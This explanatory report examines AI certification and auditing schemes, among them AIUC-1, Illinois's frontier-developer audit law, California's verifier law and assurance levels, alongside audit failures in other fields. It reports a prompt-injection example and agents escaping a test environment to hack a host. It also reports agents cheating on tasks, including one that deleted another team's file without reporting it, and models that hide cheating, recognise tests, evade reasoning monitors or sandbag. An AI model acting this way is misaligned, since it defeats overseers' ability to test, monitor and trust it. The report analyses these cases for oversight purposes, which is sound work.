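In a September 2026 press release (APA-OTS, *Vertrauenswürdige KI*), TRUSTIFAI said that the method had been used in numerous projects and that companies need not wait for the European standards to be finished. The press release and the paper by Schweighofer and colleagues both come from the organisations behind the scheme. The statistical method is sound on its own terms, and readers can check it. But to judge whether certified products cause fewer problems in use, an outsider would need a list of certificate holders and a record of their failures.

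### AIUC-1 and repeated attacks

Agents need different tests because a wrong action can do damage before anyone reads the output. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker might hide an instruction such as "refund this customer $500" in an email, and an agent that processes the email might obey it. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has warned that agents bring new risks such as malfunction and reduced human oversight (Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*).

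AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society. For example, a vendor must flag high-risk outputs for a person to review. At least every three months, a third party must also test whether the agent can be provoked into offensive, biased or deceptive answers (CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*). An auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, one of the audit firms. Mindgard reports that the attack library contains more than 5,000 scenarios and grows every quarter, and that AIUC revises the standard on the same schedule. The January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents.

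These tests cover the agent's behaviour, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not, and they are more frequent than the yearly visits under TRUSTED AI. They still leave gaps, because a vendor that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions between quarterly tests.

The 3/n rule would also be misleading here, because many of the 5,000 scenarios are variants of the same attack, as Mindgard explains, and because attackers do not choose attacks at random. An attacker who finds a technique that works can keep using it.

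In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive and teacher with long experience of such certificates, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore chooses what to certify, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about orders and then sell a version that can also cancel them. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools and model version the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

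Public registers do not yet contain those answers. Since June 2026, companies on a register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, have been able to display an AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance (2026)). The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a maker of sales-coaching software, gives the version of the standard and a date, 21 July 2025, but no test results. A certificate from that date would have needed renewal a year later, so a buyer who finds the entry should ask for the current one.

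The more serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. Zeltser says AIUC also runs the technical tests, but Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff look for gaps before the audit and help the vendor close them, a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. This is convenient for the vendor, but AIUC may then have to judge its own advice. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, forbids certifiers from consulting for their clients for much the same reason.

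Established organisations have nonetheless joined the scheme. BSI offers the audit of a vendor's policies and controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the American accountants' institute, AICPA, formed a partnership with AIUC in October (Bramwell (2026), *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Together they combine AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data (The Professions Cloud (2026), *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). A month later the accounting-software company BlackLine announced its certificate (Bramwell (2026), *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). These developments show demand for certification, and experienced auditors may well improve the work. They are weak evidence that certified agents are safer, because BSI and AICPA's members can earn fees from the audits, and the Cloud Security Alliance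 helped to develop the standard.

### Would an insurer demand honest tests?

AIUC's answer to the conflict of interest is that insurance gives it a reason to be strict. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues in Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1* that if AIUC certifies a bad agent and the agent causes a loss, AIUC suffers too. An insurer who will pay for an accident therefore wants to know about the fault, even though the vendor paying for the certificate wants to pass. Fortune (2025) recounts encouraging precedents that AIUC cites, including Underwriters Laboratories, which grew out of the insurance industry and tested electrical appliances, and the crash tests that car insurers developed.

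Zeltser compares AIUC instead with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is not quite fair, since the agencies did not have to cover investors' losses, though AIUC may not have to cover much of its clients' losses either. According to Mindgard, a licensed insurer pays the claims, while AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission. Part of that commission may depend on the size of the losses.

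Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $50,000 and AIUC keeps 15%, or $7,500. If the agent then causes a loss of $1 million, the other insurer pays it. AIUC might lose a bonus and, after several such claims, the insurer's willingness to work with it. This gives AIUC an incentive to test strictly, but a weaker and slower one than if it had to pay the $1 million itself. The other insurer has a stronger reason to insist on strict tests, so it would be more reassuring if that insurer chose the tester or checked a sample of the tester's work.

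Even an insurer with the right incentive needs to know which test results predict losses, and it has very little data. Suppose it covers 100 agents for a year and receives no claims. If the agents are independent, the true rate of claims could still be as high as 3% a year. At $1 million per claim, the expected loss per agent could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $30,000, so one year without claims hardly helps to set the premium. If the insurer covers only certified agents, it also won't see how often uncertified ones fail, so it can't tell whether the certificate makes a difference.

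The agents' risks may not be independent either. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents and bought the first policy based on AIUC-1, says that agents built on its platform may already meet up to 75% of the requirements. One customer's agent got its certificate in four weeks (AINews). Shared safeguards save a great deal of work, but a flaw in them could lead to many claims at once.

The lack of data supports both sides to some extent. An insurer that cannot consult past claims has more reason to pay for good tests, because it has little else to judge the risk by. But it can also protect itself without testing, by capping payouts or excluding the risks it understands least. The vendor may then have a certificate and an insurance policy that does not cover the failure its customers were worried about.

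Insurers also have a reason to test only for harms that lead to claims. A customer who loses money because an agent cancelled the wrong order will probably complain and may sue. An applicant whom the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects will seldom find out, so an insurer could profit from insuring that tool for years without checking how many good applicants it rejects.

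## Independent audits of frontier models

A certifier of AI agents can ask what a particular agent is for, but a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may answer customers' complaints, write software and tutor chemistry students on the same day. Legislators have mostly regulated the companies that develop such models rather than trying to certify the models as products. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers.

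### Why product certification fits badly

A tester needs to know a product's intended use to choose test cases. The maker of the CV-screening tool can sample CVs from the occupations its customers recruit for. But nobody can list everything people will ask of a frontier model, let alone how often they will ask it, so an error rate on one set of questions is weak evidence of the error rate on others.

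A frontier model can also do harm before anyone sells it, so a check at the point of sale can come too late. According to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

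In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its security and how it decides on releases. They call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might find that a model refuses dangerous questions but not learn that the company's own researchers use a version with the safeguards removed.

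There is also no agreed pass mark. Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes the results of its own tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In these tests, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of defeating the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of defeating those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. Astra is clearly better, but there is no standard for deciding whether either rate is low enough. A tolerable rate is even harder to set because a successful attempt is still a long way from a weapon.

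### What Illinois requires

The governor signed SB 315 in the first week of July. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. The audits apply to any "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

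The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out what the auditor checks. Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and assesses its internal controls.

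Each developer sets its own danger thresholds, so two companies with very different thresholds could both get a clean audit. One company's framework might block the release of any model that raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task from 10% to 20%, while another's allows a rise to 40%. Similarly, two companies with very different limits on bias can both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Illinois does make it unlawful for a developer to break its own framework. This also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although anyone can read the published frameworks and compare them.

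An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. As with New York City's bias audits, no public body has to accredit the auditor.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The bill doesn't expressly mention access to the model itself or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer could argue that an audit of compliance needs only documents.

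Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The attorney general can also ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Another clause of the bill implies that officials may hold an unredacted version, so it is unclear how much they will see.

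Under the Illinois law, a bad audit does not stop a model's release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a much stricter system in a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A qualified third party would test powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government would block models that fail. That system would need someone to set the passing standards, which Illinois leaves to developers.

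### California, New York and the EU

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third built on one template, after California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 53 required one, with an annual report on whether the developer had followed its own protocol, but the legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill.

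Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. That is fair if verification means checking whether developers did what they promised. In California, a regulator or journalist can read a developer's promise to test every model for help with biological weapons. An auditor in Illinois should also be able to check the records to see whether staff ran those tests on the model they released.

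The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not need the conformity assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these rules. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report on their models to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Fortune (2026) reports that some readers think parts of the Act and the code imply a need for independent auditors. Signatories can use the code to help show that they comply with the Act, but only a harmonised standard would give them a presumption of conformity, and the Commission had not requested one by October 2026.

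### Verifiers with a state's approval

California has instead worked on deciding who is fit to audit. Under the original 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. In return for certification, developers would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

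The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) criticised this severely. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. Certifiers competing for clients would also have a reason to lower their standards, which the committee called a "race to the bottom". The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself.

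Supporters, including academics and civil society experts, replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to keep up and that private experts could revise their standards more quickly. This is a good argument for using private experts, but it only weakly supports immunity. As the state's consumer attorneys pointed out, a company can already tell a court that it followed a respected standard, and the court can decide whether that was enough.

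McNerney first agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption of due care that an injured person could rebut. The final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, drops the presumption too. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. It must consider the organizations' technical staff, methods and independence. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the terms may not depend on the result.

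California will designate verifiers, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois requires audits but does not approve the auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated verifier for its Illinois audit, but probably not for the first one, because verifiers can't apply until California's criteria exist, and the deadline for those criteria is the day the Illinois duty begins.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would put both parts in one law. According to the Assembly committee, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed that a federal centre license the verifiers and that large developers retain one twice a year. The verifier would also judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, so the company in the earlier example would have to defend its 40% threshold.

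### Four levels of assurance

An "independent audit" could mean three weeks of questioning a chatbot or years of access to everything its developer does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much checking supports an audit's conclusion. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
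|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, some internal information, the company's own statements | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; differences between written policy and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
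| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, any staff or records they ask for | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

Suppose a company says it tested its new model before release and found that the model couldn't help with a serious cyberattack. At level 1, auditors run their own attack tests for a few weeks and largely trust the company about everything else. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, look up who approved the release, and compare the model they examined with the one customers use. At level 3, they track the company's use of computing power to see whether it has trained a stronger model it did not mention.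 At level 4, they assume the company is trying to deceive them and also check the chips and logs that the computing figures come from.

The levels measure confidence in an audit's finding, so a level 3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. If a company advertises that it was "audited at level 3" without giving the conclusion, readers can't tell whether its safeguards are good.

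Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible, and thought them possible in 2027 only with heavy investment. Several authors work for organisations that test models or sell AI insurance, such as METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and more auditing would probably bring them business. The scale is still useful because auditors using it must state what they took on trust.

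Illinois does not specify a level. Its auditors may see the kind of internal documents included in level 2, but they have no express right to the model access included even in level 1. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, so an informed reader should be able to estimate the audit's level.

### Capture, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as in most of the private schemes. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may still expect a friendly report to bring next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and want research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend directly on the company. They also suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants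 of listed companies.

Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to apply when there are so few clients. In other fields, guidance often treats a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only income was equal fees from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each. Large accounting or product-testing firms could stay below the limit, but they would need to bring in AI safety specialists, many of whom own shares in the developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares and require everyone else on the team to disclose them. They also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, as Illinois requires.

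Developers worry that an auditor could leak a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or reveal their methods to a competitor. Secure rooms, monitored computers and confidentiality agreements can reduce that risk, as they do when one company inspects another before buying it. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets a developer and an auditor run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

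The public worries that the company will redact anything important. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor certify that the published summary is fair. Illinois does not require this, and adding the requirement would take little effort.

The shortage of auditors seems the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. In a letter opposing another California bill, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They have an interest in saying so, but Fortune also reports that finding enough qualified auditors is a problem for the scheme. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, accrediting individuals and letting a lead auditor subcontract the specialised work. They also warn that requiring more audits than the field can supply encourages corner-cutting.

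Firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Illinois gave the market about eighteen months' notice, and its law covers only a handful of very large companies. If ten developers each bought a $1 million level 2 audit every year, together they would spend $10 million annually. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the shortage is probably of people who understand both the models and the weapons or cyberattacks in question. These experts may also fear being sued for far more than they are paid. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, because auditors might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models.

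The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, wrote that third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. That is true, since an auditor who visits once a year can't run a company's daily safety work, but that work still needs to be checked.

### What outside tests find

Gray Swan researchers tested 20 AI models as agents in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. They published the results in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

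GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%. A gap this wide is useful to buyers, especially since most public safety data come from the developers themselves, according to InternetUA. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train a model to pass them.

The score is an average over the scenarios, so it can hide poor results in one area, as China's 90% mark can. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of the runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembled that one scenario should avoid the first agent, but would need the results for each scenario to tell the two agents apart.

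Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted cheating in tests of hacking ability, where a model must find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The rates also can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Forkast reports that the testing organisation METR, using its own tasks, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated before.

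Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is a poor substitute for monitoring it. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but an auditor needs the logs whether or not they did.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published with the model's release in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested (evaluation awareness). In some tests, Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra had the best score for cheating, but these findings make its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. They do not show that Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests or behaved better because it did.

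Evaluation awareness makes a pass weaker evidence because a test samples a model's behaviour, and the sample is misleading if the model behaves differently during testing. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the shortcut in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. If the model recognises every test, it could complete 3,000 runs without a failure, and the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.1% even though the rate in real use is still 5%. Running more tests of the same kind would increase the testers' confidence without correcting the error.

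The same problem affects tests of dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately does badly on a biology test, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear too weak to need strong safeguards. But Forkast reports that in one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers were measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that adjusts its behaviour to a wrong guess still gives testers an unrepresentative result.

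Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by building them from actual tasks, and compare the results with what monitors find in ordinary use. With access to a model's internal activity, they can also look for signs that it has recognised a test. An auditor who only sends questions through an interface can't look for these signs, which is a strong practical argument for at least the second assurance level.

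### Safety cases and models that stay inside the company

If no set of tests is conclusive, a developer has to explain why its evidence is good enough. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that the new UN regulation requires from makers of automated vehicles. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

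A safety case for such a model might claim that the model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer would have to show how the network blocks connections, who can change the settings, and what happened when testers or other models tried to get out. A reviewer can challenge each step. If the tests covered only one of two data centres, the claim is unproven for the other. Evaluation awareness undermines this kind of evidence less than it undermines a test score, because a blocked connection stays blocked whether or not the model behaves well. But the safety case can still omit a danger its writers did not think of, and if only OpenAI staff review it, it remains a first-party assessment. At the second assurance level, outside auditors would check most of the safety case themselves.

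Reviewing a model before staff use it is important because a company can run a powerful model for months without selling it. In Illinois, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. For internal use, the developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also normally send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks every three months.

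The duty to report incidents does not cover every loss of control over a model. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody is reportable mainly if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not if the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. An escape by a research model that simply found an open internet connection might therefore never appear in an incident report. The annual auditor could still find it in the company's records, if the company kept them and the auditor asked for them.

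## Which risks certification can reduce

Some of the eight cases limit a harm to a known level, while others establish only that a company did what it had promised. For example, the authority that approves a lane-keeping system has a formula for the collisions the car must avoid. An auditor in Illinois may learn that a research model escaped its test environment, but cannot calculate from this how likely another escape is.

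| Case | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Who pays | Pass mark | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and quality system, sometimes the AI itself | The provider, or a notified body for some biometrics and regulated products | The provider | None in the Act | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 | How the company manages AI | A certifier for the first, often the company itself for the second | The company | None for the product | Risks the company identifies, or breaches of the AI Act |
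| US medical devices | The device and its planned changes | The FDA, then the maker for planned updates | The maker, through fees, and taxpayers | Set for each device | Injury and wrong diagnosis |
| Vehicles in Europe | Design, test vehicles, update system | An approval authority or its laboratory | The carmaker | Yes for lane keeping, only a general standard for driverless cars | Deaths and injuries on the road |
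| New York City hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and ethnicity | An independent auditor | The employer or vendor | None | Discrimination |
| Chinese generative AI | Training data and sampled answers | The provider or an agency it hires | The provider | 90% acceptable answers | 31 listed risks, from subversion to privacy |
| Private certificates | One application or agent | A certifier or testing firm | The vendor | Varies (under TRUSTED AI, the maker sets it) | Errors, attacks and data leaks |
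| Frontier developers in Illinois | Whether the developer follows its own framework | An independent auditor | The developer | None | Catastrophes |

### When a test can limit a risk

The harm a product does in a year is roughly N × p × h, where N is the number of uses, p is the share of uses in which it fails, and h is the share of failures that hurt someone. A test before release can limit only p. If scan-reading software handles 3,000 test scans without a misreading, p is probably below 0.1%, and hospitals that use it for 100,000 scans a year can expect at most about 100 misreadings. Up to 50 patients are affected if radiologists catch half of those misreadings, and up to ten if they catch 90%.

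The test can limit the harm as well only if four conditions hold. The harm must be defined, or the tester won't know what to count. It must be measurable before release, which rules out a companion chatbot's effect on somebody who talks to it for two years. The tester must know how people will use the product, so that the test cases resemble real ones. And the harm must depend more on the product than on its user, because otherwise h can change a lot while p stays the same.

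Bisconti and Galisai give a good example of the last problem. Software that predicts when factory equipment will fail does little by itself, so the danger depends on how operators read its predictions, how the maintenance schedule changes, and whether false alarms have led staff to ignore its warnings.

A pass mark does not guarantee that these conditions hold. China's 90% pass mark for chatbots does not meet the third condition, because a chatbot has no single known use.

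### Seven kinds of harm

Certification is best at reducing the risk of physical injury from a machine that operates in a limited setting. For a lane-keeping system in such a setting, a test can address almost all of the collision risk, because a collision is easy to define, testers can stage one car cutting in front of another, and the system does the braking itself. A test addresses only part of the risk on city streets, where no list of test events can be complete, or when a driver has to supervise the system, because a crash then also depends on whether the driver was watching.

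Certification can partly reduce the risk of diagnostic error. Testers can measure the software's accuracy on stored scans from patients whose later diagnosis is known, but the doctor's response is harder to test. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients have a tumour, and the software flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. In 1,000 scans it will raise four or five correct alarms and about 50 false ones. A radiologist who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm too, even if it is correct. Testers could detect this in a trial in a working hospital, but not with stored scans.

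Certification can also partly address discrimination. Auditors can measure it for groups they can identify, but people disagree about how to define it. If 50 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women are qualified, a perfectly accurate tool selects exactly those people, and the men's impact ratio (their selection rate divided by the women's) is 0.83. To equalize the selection rates, the tool would have to reject some qualified women or accept some unqualified men. A laboratory can measure both unequal selection rates and errors in judging who is qualified, but somebody else has to decide which matters more.

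Certification can partly reduce the risk from security flaws. An assessor can establish with near certainty that an agent needs a person's approval for any refund above $100. Resistance to attack is harder to establish because attackers do not choose their inputs at random, so the failure rate in a test does not predict the rate in use.

Certification does little to reduce deliberate misuse. A fraudster and a bank's security trainer may both ask for a convincing phishing email, and the harm comes from what the fraudster does with it. Testers can measure how often a model's safeguards fail, but someone refused by one model can try another, and anyone who can download a model's weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

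Certification also does little to reduce harms that build up across society, because each assessment covers one product. Suppose ten employers use ten unrelated CV-screening tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten employers buy the same tool and apply the same criteria, the chance is 20%. The error rate on the certificate is the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to look at market shares to notice the difference.

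Loss of control of an advanced system meets almost none of the conditions under which certification can reduce a risk. People disagree about what counts as loss of control, the system's uses are open-ended, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Certifying the model's behaviour therefore does little to reduce this risk, though an auditor can still verify particular precautions, such as a blocked network connection.

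### Auditors in Gujarat

All this assumes that assessors report what they find. In every row of the table, the company that wants a good result pays at least part of the cost, and in most it also chooses the assessor.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and they normally hire and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment included all 473 eligible plants around two large cities. For two years, a randomly chosen half had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of these auditors' readings. In the second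 year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeats earned 50% more than the least accurate ones.

The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors under the old system were paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

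The new system cut false passes by about 80% across all pollutants. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants improved most. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people.

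Gujarat's rules already included the usual safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. California's plan to approve AI verifiers is a similar safeguard, and this evidence suggests that it will not be enough. It is less clear what would be enough, because the researchers introduced all their changes together and could not separate the effects. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For example, without repeat visits, a plant could still secretly pay its assigned auditor.

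### Privacy seals for untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that companies displayed on their websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among about half a million of the most visited websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. Its software signed up to each site with a new email address to count the junk mail, and installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

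Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but 0.17% of trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites gain a lot from looking safe, and they could get the seal easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments.

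TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. It also fairly pointed out that its standards concerned privacy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. But visitors probably didn't read the seal so narrowly. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. According to the US consumer regulator, FTC (2015), it also skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly rechecks between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 per missed check, and that its chief executive called the problems isolated.

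A stricter seal from BBBOnLine did better, with three untrustworthy sites among 287. This is encouraging, but the count is small, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one in its approved design. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland (separate from TÜV Austria), had approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. A 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*), sets out the facts. The fraud began in late 2002. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain the approved gel, but bought none of it. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and in later audits, but did not detect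 the fraud. French inspectors discovered it in March 2010.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the certifier was a victim of PIP's fraud, as the French criminal courts had found, and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) partly supports this view of its role. Under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but it had to act if it saw evidence that a device might not comply. National law determined whether patients could claim compensation from it.

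National courts then reached very different results. In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof held in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) that the certifier's contract with PIP gave patients no rights, though liability outside the contract remained possible. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, reports in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that German courts still dismissed the claims in more than 240 decisions, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

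French courts were more sympathetic. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the Cour de cassation had earlier ruled that, since the auditors said they had checked the raw material records, they should have investigated further. In February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence upheld TÜV's liability and accepted the claims of 13,456 women (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected the claims of another 6,205 because their documents did not establish that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) gives the award as €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.

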